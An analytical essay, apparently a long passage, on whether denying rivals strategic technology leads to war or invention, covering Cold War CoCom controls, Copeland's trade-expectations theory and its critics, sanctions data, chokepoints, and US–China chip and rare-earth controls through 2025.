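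Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, too wide a range to be of much use. American officials disagreed about whether Soviet propellers had become quieter before or after the sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. Many people who used the figures also had other aims. The CIA officer recalled that Defense Department officials leaked the intelligence to win money for submarines, and that critics of Japan in Congress used it in a quarrel over the trade deficit.

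The extent of the cheating is better established. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*, Norwegian police found that a Kongsberg subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union 140 computerized milling devices through other countries between 1974 and 1984. They also found violations by other European and Japanese companies. Each firm that broke the rules gave its competitors a reason to do the same, since a company that refused an order would lose the sale without keeping the machine from the Soviets.

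### The 1982 pipeline dispute

In the early 1980s West European companies were supplying pipe and compressors for a pipeline to bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. CoCom did not restrict this equipment. But in December 1981, after Poland's Communist government declared martial law, President Reagan banned American companies from supplying it. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their European subsidiaries and to European companies that used American designs under license.

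The ban infuriated the allies. It threatened jobs in Britain during a recession, and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." France's foreign minister said that the United States had declared economic warfare on its own allies. European governments also resented that American farmers could still sell grain to Moscow. They told their companies to ignore the ban and fulfill their contracts, and France ordered the French subsidiary of an American company, Dresser, to deliver its compressors. Washington responded by cutting off some of the firms that defied the ban from American goods.

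Reagan gave way and lifted the ban in November 1982, in return for allied promises to study tighter limits on trade with the Soviet bloc. Poland did not formally end martial law until eight months later, in July 1983. Soviet gas began reaching France through the new system in 1984. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites the judgment that the embargo left the Soviet Union "virtually unaffected".

In November 1981, a month before the first sanctions, the CIA gave Reagan a fairly accurate forecast. It told him that an embargo on oil and gas equipment would hurt the Soviet Union more than any other measure short of a general trade embargo, because gas was going to be its main source of new energy and foreign currency. It added that the United States could not achieve much alone. The West never imposed such an embargo together, so the pipeline does not show that the Soviet Union was invulnerable to one.

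### What the controls achieved

In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who ran the Defense Department's export controls and had served on Bucy's panel, estimated that the controls had contributed to a two-to-five-year American lead in electronics. Philip Hanson, an economist who studied Soviet imports of Western technology, concluded in 1981 that the CoCom embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. In 1982 the CIA reported that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in using integrated circuits in weapons.

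The Defense Department later used documents from a KGB officer code-named Farewell to calculate that the American lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. If the lead shrank steadily, it would have been about nine years in 1978, roughly double the top of Mountain's range. The two figures may measure different things, such as chips in a laboratory and chips in a missile. Both came from a department that wanted strong controls. Mountain's figure helped to justify those controls, and the later one helped to tighten them.

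The cost to the Soviet economy as a whole was small. In 1953 the CIA estimated that even ending all trade with the West would cost the bloc 1.3 percent of its output in the first year, falling to 0.5 percent in the fourth and about 0.4 percent after that. The damage would have been greater in a few industries. Losing imports of certain fine wires and refined metals, for example, might have halved the bloc's production of electron tubes used in radios and radar.

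The Soviet economy made poor use of the technology it did get, so this evidence doesn't settle how much of the technology gap the controls caused. A factory manager had to meet a production quota, and installing a new process could mean missing it. Military designers had the best engineers and equipment, but little of what they learned reached civilian factories. Hanson found managers at chemical plants so unwilling to work without guidance that British suppliers had to rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three counterclockwise turns. In 1976, however, Bucy's panel had judged the Soviet Union well prepared to absorb the technologies the panel studied.

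The controls may have caused some of this difficulty. If teaching is the best way to transfer technology, as Bucy's panel believed, a machine smuggled in without an instructor is worth much less than the same machine bought legally. But the chemical plants had British instructors and still remained dependent on foreign help, so the Soviet system was probably the larger cause. CoCom most likely added some years to a lag that Soviet electronics would have had anyway.

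### Why denial did not lead to attack

American officials worried that economic pressure could lead to war. A February 1951 report to President Truman, preserved in the CIA's *Processing and Manufacturing* file, rejected a complete embargo partly because it would raise the risk of another blockade of Berlin. The report argued that selective controls on machinery, bearings, electronics and a few metals could do most of the same damage. An analysis by the agency that ran the Marshall Plan, which the State Department published alongside its own study, warned that denying the bloc all machinery and essential raw materials would force it to retaliate, after which there might be "no turning back short of military war."

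The United States chose selective export controls, so the Soviet Union never faced a cutoff like the 1941 oil embargo on Japan. Forty years of peace under CoCom are therefore weak evidence that a total embargo would have been safe.

The controls also took away much less than Japan had lost in 1941. The bloc earned only about 1 percent of its income from trade with the outside world. The Soviet Union had its own oil and by the mid-1970s produced more than any other country. It was more vulnerable on food. Soviet spending on imported grain rose from $101 million in 1970 to $4.4 billion in 1980, and in 1981 the CIA thought the country needed large imports even in good years. But much of the grain fed livestock, so losing it would have meant less meat rather than famine. CoCom did not restrict food, and when President Carter limited American grain sales in 1980 over the invasion of Afghanistan,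 the Soviet Union bought grain from Argentina and other countries.

Soviet leaders also had no deadline for acting. In 1953 the CIA expected the bloc to replace nearly all its Western imports within about four years. Natural rubber was one possible exception, but the bloc had enough for five years, or ten if it saved it for essentials such as aircraft tires. Unlike Japan's fleet, the Soviet armed forces could keep using the weapons they had, and smuggling reduced the controls' effect on new ones.

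Nuclear weapons made war far more dangerous to the Soviet Union than anything CoCom could do. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and the CIA's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) judged that Soviet leaders believed each side strongly deterred the other. They also seem to have thought that time was on their side. The CIA's *National Intelligence Estimate* on Soviet strategy said they regarded the victory of Communism as inevitable and expected to win it mainly through politics, a belief that gave them little reason to launch a preventive attack.

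Nuclear deterrence would probably have prevented a war over export controls even if the controls had hurt the Soviet Union more. But they did so little harm that Soviet leaders would have had no good reason to start a war even without nuclear weapons. We cannot tell from the Cold War whether deterrence or the harm from the controls would have mattered more under a harsher cutoff.

Moscow retaliated in smaller ways. In 1949 it sharply reduced sales of manganese and chrome, which American steelmakers needed, and the United States found other suppliers. In 1981 the CIA predicted that the Soviet Union would respond to economic warfare with self-sufficiency, tighter discipline at home and a "more truculent foreign policy", but it did not predict an attack.

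### How far the comparison with China holds

CoCom's members dissolved it in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia, is not directed at any particular country, and leaves each member to decide what to sell. The United States has instead controlled exports to China through its own rules and separate negotiations with allies.

*Hard Then, Harder Now*, published in the *Texas National Security Review*, draws three lessons from CoCom for export controls on China. First, narrow controls tend to grow, because civilian technology has military uses, presidents use controls in unrelated disputes, and politicians compete to look tough. Second, the target country finds ways around the controls, and this gets easier as more goods are listed. Third, pressuring allies to comply damages alliances. The article recommends keeping controls selective and not penalizing allied companies.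 It also advises against a new CoCom, because countries that depend on trade with China might refuse to join if they had to choose sides openly.

The lesson about allies probably matters more today. Trade with the Warsaw Pact never exceeded 10 percent of the CoCom countries' total, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. CoCom's decisions also bound every member at the same time, whereas the United States now often announces controls before its partners do. Chinese companies have used the delay to stockpile chips and machines.

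CoCom's record on evasion is harder to apply to China. China absorbs foreign technology far better than the Soviet Union did, so it gains more from each smuggled machine. But the Soviets could look for milling machines in Japan, France and elsewhere, while only one company, ASML, sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. These machines are also much harder to smuggle than a crate of chips, because each costs well over $100 million and needs ASML's engineers to keep it running. CoCom's leaks may therefore be a good guide to chip smuggling but a poor guide to smuggling of the machines that make chips.

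The Soviet case is reassuring about the risk of war mainly to the extent that China's situation is similar. It is similar in that China has nuclear weapons and would keep the chips it already owns. But China claims Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Soviet Union had no comparable claim. Soviet leaders also had little reason to believe that falling a few years behind in computers would decide the Cold War, whereas Chinese leaders might come to believe that falling behind in AI would be similarly decisive.

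## Attempts to test whether denial causes war or invention, 1996 to 2026

Japan attacked after it lost American oil, while the Soviet Union lived under export controls for forty years without attacking. A few famous cases cannot show which response is more common, so political scientists have looked for patterns in two centuries of crises and in data on thousands of pairs of countries. Economists have studied whether industries that lose a supplier invent a way around the loss. Almost none of this research isolates the effect of denying a rival a strategic input, so it provides only indirect evidence.

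### Copeland's theory of trade expectations

In a 1996 article, the political scientist Dale Copeland proposed that trade can either prevent war or cause it, depending on how leaders expect their trade to fare. He tested the theory in a 2015 book, *Economic Interdependence and War*. The theory tries to settle an old dispute between liberals, who argue that trade prevents war because fighting would destroy the trade, and realists, who reply that a state that depends on others is vulnerable and may use force to become less so.

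He begins by assuming that leaders of great powers care about the long-term security of their states, and not about their citizens' welfare or their own time in office. No higher authority protects these states, so they need military power, which depends in the long run on a strong economy. Few great powers have all the raw materials and markets they need at home, so they trade.

*Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016) contains three reviews of Copeland's book and his reply, which uses a numerical example to show how trade makes a country dependent. A country produces 100 on its own and 110 with trade. If its partner cuts it off, its output falls to 85 rather than 100, because it has reorganized its economy around imports. Its dependence is 110 − 85 = 25. Liberals usually count only the 10 it gains from trade, and realists only the 15 by which it ends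 up worse off than before it traded. If the partner's output would fall from 107 to 95, the partner's dependence is only 12, which gives it more leverage.

The country's expected output also depends on how likely it thinks a cutoff is. If p is the chance that trade continues, it can expect an output of 110p + 85(1 − p), which is 107.5 when p is 90 percent but only 90 when p is 20 percent. Below 60 percent, it expects to do worse than if it had never traded. The current volume of trade can therefore be a misleading guide to whether countries have a reason to get along. Germany traded heavily before 1914 but, in Copeland's account, feared that its rivals would shut it out. The United States and the Soviet Union traded little in 1972, but both had a reason to get along because they expected to trade more.

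A government that expects to lose access also expects its economy, and later its army, to fall behind. Fighting now may therefore look better than staying at peace, by the same reasoning that leads to preventive attacks. So dependence favors peace only while leaders expect access to last.

Expectations can also worsen through what Copeland calls a trade-security spiral. A state worried about its supplies builds a navy or takes control of the places they come from. Its trading partners see this as aggression and restrict trade, which confirms its fear and leads it to expand further. Copeland (2022), in *When Trade Leads to War*, describes Japan in the 1930s this way. As Britain, France and the United States retreated into closed trading blocs, Japan tightened its hold on its neighbors to compensate, which gave the other powers new grounds for restrictions.

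Both sides have reason to avoid the spiral if they see it coming, so something has to set it off. Morelli and Sonno (2017), in *On Economic Interdependence and War*, list Copeland's six causes. The less dependent state may restrict trade because of its partner's quarrels with other great powers, unrest in a small country that both need, or another power's move against a third country. It may also do so because it is running out of raw materials, because its legislature blocks a trade policy that its executive wants, or because it fears its partner's economic growth. That fear of growth is the usual motive for technology denial, and it is especially hard to ease because the target can do so only by growing more slowly.

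### The test in forty cases

Copeland could not test the theory directly with statistics, because nobody has surveyed past leaders about the trade they expected. He instead used documents and historians' accounts to study 40 periods between 1790 and 1991 in which great powers moved toward war or crisis, or ended a long rivalry. For each period, he asked whether economic interdependence had mattered and, if so, which theory best explained what leaders did.

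Interdependence played a moderate or strong part in 30 of the 40 cases. Trade expectations explained at least part of the decision in 26 of those 30, which is the source of the book's often-quoted figure of 86.7 percent. Those 26 are 65 percent of all 40 cases. Economic realism, Copeland's name for the view that dependence pushes states to expand regardless of their expectations about trade, explained at least part of the decision in 28 percent of the 40, and the liberal view did in 7 percent. More than one theory could get credit for the same case.

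Benjamin Fordham, one of the three reviewers, doubts that anyone could study 40 such periods closely enough. The book covers the European wars of 1792 to 1801 in only a few sentences, relying on two works by other political scientists. Copeland answers that he kept the ten cases unrelated to trade short and accepted historians' usual explanations for them. This is reasonable for a book about trade, but the 65 percent figure therefore depends partly on other people's judgments.

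Fordham also objects that the book never defines a great power. The book counts China as one in the Opium War of 1839 but not in the Korean War. Copeland replies that he would be happy to drop China's two wars with Japan, since neither supports his theory. Dropping them would raise his score to 26 of 38, or 68 percent.

The boundaries between cases matter more. Copeland divides the Cold War into 11 periods but treats the Napoleonic Wars as one case. He says he started a new case when behavior changed sharply, when the dispute moved to a new region, or when events were largely independent of what came before, and notes that he counted the Napoleonic Wars only once even though they fit his theory. But these rules leave much to judgment. If all 11 Cold War periods supported the theory, counting them as one case would lower the score from 26 of 40 (65 percent) to 16 of 30 (53 percent).

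Copeland gives domestic politics a small role because leaders seldom mentioned it when they discussed going to war. Fordham thinks this overlooks how they became leaders. In Japan, assassinations and other pressures had removed many people who might have compromised, so those who remained had no need to discuss domestic pressure. Copeland points out that Japan's leaders still disagreed in 1941, and those who wanted a deal with Washington prevailed through three rounds of talks. But the leaders disagreed within narrow limits, as Konoe found when the army refused to withdraw from China. Fordham is right that the documents cannot show what different leaders would have decided.

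Richard Maass admires the case studies but finds that most of them do not match the theory's picture of two countries trading with each other. More often, two powers compete for a third region, as Japan and Russia did for Manchuria. Maass also asks why a state would trade with a rival that gains more from the exchange, if it will later have to cut that rival off. Copeland answers that trade encourages the rival to behave well in the meantime, and that the rival may stumble before it catches up. He gives American trade with China from 1985 to 2010 as an example. That explains why the trade began, but the stronger state may still start the conflict to win back what it has lost, which is the danger Maass describes.

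Patrick Shea, the third reviewer, questions Copeland's assumption that leaders value the distant future as much as the present. Shea argues that a country cut off from trade can slowly rebuild its old industries and return from 85 to 100, so a temporary loss might not justify a war. Copeland replies that if its rivals have grown to 115, 120 and 130 in the five years it takes to recover, the country is still far weaker relative to them.

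This explains why even a temporary loss can be dangerous, but how much leaders value the future still matters. In the earlier example based on Fearon's model, a government that valued each year at nine-tenths of the year before chose to fight, but one that valued it at seven-tenths would choose peace given the same odds and costs.

Shea also asks why Japan did not attack before it lost its oil, if expectations are what count. Copeland says that leaders try diplomacy first, and that Japan hoped for a deal until late November 1941. But if leaders can wait until a cutoff has happened and diplomacy has failed, the effect of expecting a loss is hard to distinguish from the effect of suffering one.

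In *Theoretical and Methodological Reflections on Economic Interdependence and War* (2017), the political scientist Erik Gartzke raises a broader problem. Two governments can read the same trade differently, so the theory needs to explain how leaders form their beliefs. Otherwise, almost any economic worry can count as a negative expectation after the fact. Copeland's 2022 article illustrates the risk. It suggests that Russia invaded Ukraine partly because gas discovered in Ukraine in 2010 might have ended Russia's hold over European energy. But it also says that Europe depended on Russia far more than Russia depended on Europe. In Copeland's book, mainly the more dependent state fears a cutoff and turns to force, whereas in the article the less dependent state attacked because it feared losing leverage.

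Copeland's documents establish that leaders in many crises worried about future access to trade, and that this worry sometimes hastened a war. They are much weaker evidence for the percentages, and they cannot show how often a cutoff leads to war.

### Wars after cutoffs and cutoffs without wars

Fordham, Gartzke, and Morelli and Sonno all object that Copeland chose cases in which something dramatic happened. His list includes some turns toward peace, such as the détente of the early 1970s, and he looked at the years before each crisis. But the list leaves out relationships that stayed quiet, such as Britain and the United States after their dispute over Venezuela's border in 1895–96. If trade kept such countries from reaching a crisis, his method could not detect it.

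The table uses invented numbers to show how much this matters. It compares a world in which trade cutoffs are rare with one in which they are common. In both, 1,000 disputes lead to ten wars, eight of them after a cutoff.

| | Cutoffs in 200 disputes | Cutoffs in 800 disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Wars that followed a cutoff | 8 of 10 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Disputes with a cutoff that became wars | 8 of 200 (4%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
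| Disputes without a cutoff that became wars | 2 of 800 (0.25%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |

A historian who studied only the ten wars would see the same 80 percent in both worlds, although war is 16 times as likely after a cutoff in the first world and cutoffs make no difference in the second. Even in the first world, 96 percent of cutoffs do not lead to war. A list of wars supplies only the first row of the table, but a government deciding whether to cut off a rival needs the second and third rows.

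Sanctions datasets come closer to filling in the second row. Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions, the largest for the postwar decades, lists 1,412 cases between 1945 and 2005. The Correlates of War project counts fewer than 40 wars between states in the same period. Even if each of those wars had followed a different sanctions case, fewer than 3 percent of the cases would have led to war. Some of the best-known examples are also no evidence that sanctions provoke targets to attack, because the senders attacked the target, as the United States and its allies did in Iraq in 1991 and 2003 and in Yugoslavia in 1999.

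The low rate is only mildly reassuring about denying strategic inputs. Many of the 1,412 cases were only threats, or were disputes between friendly countries over goods such as fish and steel. Very few involved a great power losing something essential to its armed forces.

Governments also avoid the cutoffs they consider most dangerous, as Washington did with Japan until 1941 and with the Soviet bloc in 1951. The sanctions they impose are therefore safer, on average, than the ones they reject.

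There is also a bias in the other direction, because states usually sanction countries they are already quarreling with. In a 2007 article, *Sanctions, Signals, and Militarized Conflict*, David Lektzian and Christopher Sprecher found that two countries were significantly more likely to have a militarized dispute after one had sanctioned the other. Such disputes include threats and shows of force as well as fighting. The sanctions and the quarrels behind them probably both contribute to the increase, but it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

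Studies of trade in general try to get around this problem. In *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade*, Feng, Huang and colleagues use data from 1962 to 2014, when air transport improved relative to shipping. The improvement raised trade more for some pairs of countries than for others, for reasons largely unrelated to how well they got along. Pairs whose trade grew because of it had fewer and less intense conflicts. Doubling the trade between two countries reduced their chance of a militarized conflict by roughly 30 percent, according to CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*.

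If the effect were the same in reverse, halving trade would raise the risk by about 43 percent. For most countries, that would be a large relative increase in a very small risk. But the study measures trade that grew as transport got cheaper. A deliberate cutoff may be more dangerous than an equal, unintended loss of trade because it also shows the target that the sender is hostile. However, a ban on a few advanced goods removes much less trade than a general embargo.

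Gartzke doubts that trade is often valuable enough to affect a decision about a major war. He found that fewer than 4 percent of pairs of countries since the Second World War traded enough that losing the trade would substantially change the cost of such a war. He suggests that trade may matter earlier, by keeping countries from becoming rivals. If so, denying technology to an established rival gives up less protection against war than the averages imply.

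Morelli and Sonno come closest to testing Copeland's idea with statistics. They measure how much two countries depend on each other by dividing the trade between them by their combined total trade. Pairs that scored higher on this measure had fewer militarized disputes. Among neighbors, disputes were more common when only one country had oil and the oil lay near the border, where the other might hope to seize it.

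They then split the pairs of neighbors into two groups by how much their exporters differed in their reliance on imported parts. Where the two countries were similar, mutual dependence was associated with peace, and the location of the oil had no clear effect. Where they differed sharply, oil near the border was associated with conflict, and dependence had no clear effect. This fits Copeland's claim that dependence promotes peace only when neither side feels much more exposed than the other. But the authors call the result preliminary, and the estimates for the effect of dependence in the two groups are close enough that the difference could be chance. The result for oil is firmer and supports the point that an input is more dangerous to withhold when the target could capture it.

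### Chokepoints as a way to prevent war

Copeland's examples mostly involve one country that depends on another for raw materials. Much modern trade runs through networks instead. Farrell and Newman argue in *Weaponised interdependence* (2019) that these networks tend to concentrate in a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining the hub that others already use. A government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

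To exploit its control of a hub, a country also needs laws and agencies that can give the hub orders. The United States and its allies could both monitor and exclude other countries through SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments. With the internet, the United States could monitor other countries but had no comparable legal power to make its companies exclude them. Such powers can grow, however, as the June 2026 license requirement for two of Anthropic's AI models showed. Oil now comes from so many sellers that its supply cannot be controlled from any single point.

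Farrell and Newman expect targets to respond by leaving the network, building another, or finding a hub of their own to use in return. Russia's behavior fits this. When Western governments discussed cutting it off from SWIFT after it annexed Crimea, Prime Minister Dmitry Medvedev threatened a reaction "without limits", and Russia began building its own payment messaging system. In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the European Union had SWIFT disconnect several large Russian banks. Russia did not attack the countries responsible, but their nuclear weapons and alliances were reason enough not to, so the case is weak evidence of how a target would treat a weaker sender.

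*The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) goes further and argues that shared chokepoints prevent war. An attacker could capture an advanced chip plant, but not the foreign suppliers of machines, software and chemicals that keep it running. As long as the attacker needs those suppliers, war would hurt it more than losing ordinary trade, which it can redirect to other buyers, as Russia did with its energy exports after 2022.

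*Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026) compares international crises that escalated with others that did not, and concludes that complex global supply chains, on the whole, promote peace. This is a better design than studying wars alone, because it includes crises that ended peacefully. But it covers only crises, so if supply chains keep some disputes from reaching that stage, the study understates their effect. It may also overstate the effect if countries build such chains mainly with partners they already trust.

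Copeland argues that a state has a motive for war if it depends heavily on others and expects to lose access to what they supply. Pham and Scholten think such a state still has no good reason to attack if conquest cannot restore the supply. Both can be right, since Copeland is describing the motive for war and Pham and Scholten are describing what war could achieve. Their argument does not cover a state that fights to deprive its rival of a plant rather than to run the plant itself.

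The two views largely agree about denial. A chokepoint restrains a rival only while the rival still gets something through it. Pham and Scholten therefore warn that broad export controls weaken this restraint by removing trade and pushing the target to make its own substitutes. They favor narrow controls with stated conditions for lifting them, but concede that a government that expects war soon might reasonably choose the technological lead instead.

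### Whether lost supplies lead to invention

Two economic historians have measured how industries respond when war interrupts trade. Both could compare places or technologies that the interruption affected strongly with others it barely affected, though neither studied technology denial.

Réka Juhász's *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (2018) examines French cotton spinning during the Napoleonic Wars. British spinners had better machines than French spinners and sold yarn for less. In 1806 Napoleon banned British goods from the parts of Europe he controlled. Smugglers kept bringing them in, but by different routes. Goods that had crossed the Channel to northern France now had to make a long detour, while the journey to southern France changed much less. The north therefore became better protected from British competition, because of geography rather than any plan to favor its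 spinners.

Juhász compared the number of mechanical spindles in each French region in 1803 and 1812. Spinning capacity grew more in regions where the cost of importing British goods rose more. Those regions were still ahead decades after the wartime interruption to trade ended, and they had higher industrial output per person into the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later.

France had imposed the ban itself, however, and the ban kept out a competitor's product. French spinners already had access to spinning machines, although Britain had forbidden their export since the eighteenth century, so the study shows them adopting a known technology rather than inventing one. The study also compares regions with each other, so it cannot show how much better or worse France did as a whole. Some of the growth in the north may have come at the expense of the south. The closest modern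 parallel is a firm that can already make an older product and gains customers when foreign rivals leave the market. A firm that does not know how to make the denied product benefits much less from such protection.

W. Walker Hanlon's *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (2015) is about Britain's loss of American cotton during the Civil War. Before the war, British mills bought more than three-quarters of their cotton from the United States. In 1861 Southern planters and merchants held cotton back, hoping to make Britain recognize the Confederacy, and the Union navy then blockaded Southern ports. British cotton imports fell by more than half. Britain had the world's strongest navy, and hundreds of thousands of its mill workers were out of work or on reduced hours, but it stayed out of the war and its mills turned to Indian cotton.

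Indian cotton was a poor substitute because it was dirtier, its fibers were shorter, and its seeds were harder to remove. Hanlon used British patent records to see whether inventors worked on these problems. Patents for cotton-spinning machinery rose sharply during the shortage, especially for machines that removed seeds, cleaned the cotton and straightened its fibers. Patents for machines used with other textiles did not rise in the same way. Patents that their owners considered worth paying to renew also increased, so the rise was not limited to low-value inventions.

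Prices suggest that the inventions worked. The price of Indian cotton relative to American returned to its prewar level as the new machines became available, because they had made Indian cotton more useful. Normally the relative price would have fallen, since mills were using much more Indian cotton compared with American.

The British inventors had several advantages that the target of a modern technology denial might lack. They belonged to the world's leading textile industry, the new machines were modest changes to ones they already built, and India could supply inferior cotton. India's parallel supercomputer succeeded in a similar way. Hanlon's result therefore supports the claim that a skilled industry will learn to use a worse input more strongly than the claim that it will learn to make the best one. Even so, many Lancashire mill workers lived on charity and poor relief until cotton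 supplies recovered.

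## American and Chinese controls, move by move, 2018 to December 2026

American controls on technology for China first targeted individual companies, then widened in October 2022 to cover the whole country's access to advanced chips. China has responded with its own controls, above all on rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets for cars, wind turbines and missiles. Each country has therefore both denied technology to the other and been denied it. Since late 2025 they have kept a partial truce, which now runs to January 2027.

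### What the United States is withholding

An AI chip performs huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. The chips need high-bandwidth memory, made of memory chips stacked in layers beside the processor. Ordinary memory supplies data too slowly and would leave the processor idle much of the time.

Chipmakers build circuits by shining light through a pattern onto silicon, a process called lithography. Older machines use deep-ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers. Extreme-ultraviolet machines use light of 13.5 nanometers, which can print much finer lines in one pass. A factory can get fairly close to those results with the older machines by printing the same layer several times, but each extra pass adds cost and spoils more chips.

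| Input | Main suppliers | Limits on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Nvidia and AMD (US), made by TSMC (Taiwan) | From October 2022 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | From December 2024 |
| Deep-ultraviolet lithography | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon and Canon (Japan) | Better machines from 2023 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML only | Never sold to China |
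| Other chipmaking machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | From October 2022 |
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US), Siemens EDA (German-owned) | Some from 2022, all for several weeks in 2025 |

Only some of these companies are based in the United States, but nearly all of them use American parts or software. ASML, for example, makes the light sources for its extreme-ultraviolet machines in San Diego. The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology, which lets Washington claim authority over many of the companies based elsewhere.

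### ZTE and Huawei, 2018 to 2020

In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, for seven years. ZTE had admitted to selling American technology to Iran and had then lied about punishing the employees responsible. Because it depended on American chips and software, ZTE stopped most of its operations within a month. President Trump offered to help after an appeal from China's leader, Xi Jinping. Washington lifted the ban in July, after ZTE paid a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted American-approved compliance monitors.

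The ban worked as compellence for much the same reasons as Truman's pressure on de Gaulle in 1945. ZTE could not survive without its supplier, and it could comply by paying money and removing managers. But the ban also showed Beijing that Washington could shut down a large Chinese company within weeks.

Huawei, a much larger maker of network equipment, could not escape restrictions by paying a fine, because American officials suspected that its equipment could help Chinese intelligence. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, which meant that suppliers needed a license to send it American goods. Huawei kept buying chips made in Taiwan, so in May and August 2020 the department extended the foreign direct product rule to chips made for Huawei anywhere with American tools or software. TSMC stopped supplying it that September. Huawei's revenue fell by about 29 percent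 in 2021, although it had built up a large stock of chips.

### The chip rules of 2022 to 2024

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licenses for sales to China of chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. BIS scored arithmetic speed by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip needed a license if it scored at least 4,800 and exchanged data at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 could perform 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia reduced that rate to 400 gigabytes a second, renamed the chip the A800 and kept selling it in China.

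The same rule limited the supply of machines to factories making advanced chips and barred Americans from helping those factories without a license. Keeping the machines out of China required Dutch and Japanese cooperation, and both governments introduced their own limits in 2023. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, says BIS asserted authority over ASML's lithography machines until the Dutch had comparable controls.

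On October 17, 2023, BIS dropped the test of data exchange, closing the gap that Nvidia had used with the A800, which exchanged data more slowly but kept its arithmetic speed. Nvidia then designed the H20 with reduced arithmetic speed, so that it scored 2,368, just below a new, lower threshold of 2,400. The H20 was poor for training large models, but its memory was faster than that of the H100, Nvidia's best chip at the time, so it was good at running trained models.

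On December 2, 2024, BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and 24 more kinds of chipmaking equipment, and added 140 organizations to the Entity List. CSIS counts an average of ten Chinese additions to the list a year from 2014 to 2018, then 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024, though many of the later ones had helped Russia get around export controls.

Jake Sullivan had set out the reasoning in a speech on September 16, 2022, three weeks before the first rule. He said the United States used to be content with staying a couple of generations ahead, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. He also called the policy a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a small number of technologies, and in April 2023 he denied that it amounted to a technology blockade. A small yard limits how many technologies Washington withholds, but not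 how far behind China may fall in them. Sullivan named nothing China could do to get the chips back.

BIS said it imposed the rules because China used these chips to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a broader aim of keeping Chinese companies from the computing power they need for leading AI models, civilian as well as military. That fits the rules better, since they apply to any buyer in China, including an online shop.

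China's government rejected the military explanation. Its foreign ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls to preserve its technological dominance, and in December 2022 China filed a complaint with the World Trade Organization. In March 2023 Xi said that Western countries led by the United States were containing, encircling and suppressing China. According to China's account of an April 2024 phone call, he told President Biden that China would not "sit back and watch" if the United States was determined to hold back its high-tech development. Sullivan's stated goal gave Chinese leaders good reason to expect the denial to last whatever they did, though governments also have reasons to exaggerate such grievances.

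### Gallium, germanium and antimony

On July 3, 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its limits on deep-ultraviolet machines, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licenses. Radar and fast-charging equipment use gallium, and night-vision lenses use germanium. China produced about 98 percent of the world's raw gallium and around 60 percent of its germanium. It extended the licensing requirement to some kinds of graphite that October, three days after the second American chip rule, and to antimony, which is used in bullets and flame retardants, in the summer of 2024.

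These rules required licenses for exports to all countries, so China could keep selling while it learned who was buying. On December 3, 2024, the day after the American limits on high-bandwidth memory, China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and forbade companies in other countries to pass them on.

American buyers found ways around the ban. From December 2024 to April 2025 the United States imported more than 3,800 tons of antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico, about as much as in the previous three years combined, although neither country mines much antimony. The American economy also needs only small amounts of these metals, and companies could draw on stocks. Washington did not loosen its chip controls in response.

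### Rare earths and the truce of 2025

China had a stronger position in rare earths. It mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90 percent, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The deposits are fairly common, but separating 17 chemically similar metals is slow, dirty work, and most other countries gave it up as Chinese producers undersold them. Small amounts of two of the metals, dysprosium and terbium, keep the magnets in car motors and missiles from weakening as they heat up.

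On April 4, 2025, two days after Trump announced very high tariffs, China began requiring licenses to export seven rare earths and magnets made with them. Shipments slowed at once because exporters had to apply for each sale. On May 12 the two governments agreed in Geneva to cut their tariffs, and China agreed to suspend its non-tariff countermeasures. The next day the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world might violate American export controls. Each side soon accused the other of breaking the agreement.

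CSIS writes that China stopped rare-earth exports entirely in mid-May, but Chinese customs figures show that magnet exports continued that month at about a quarter of their level a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week because it lacked magnets. China's export licensing covered every country, so European, Indian and Japanese carmakers ran short too.

Washington retaliated by cutting China off from chip-design software and from ethane, a raw material for plastics. It also suspended licenses for machine tools and aircraft equipment. In June the two sides agreed to undo most of this. China would grant rare-earth licenses, and the United States would lift its new restrictions.

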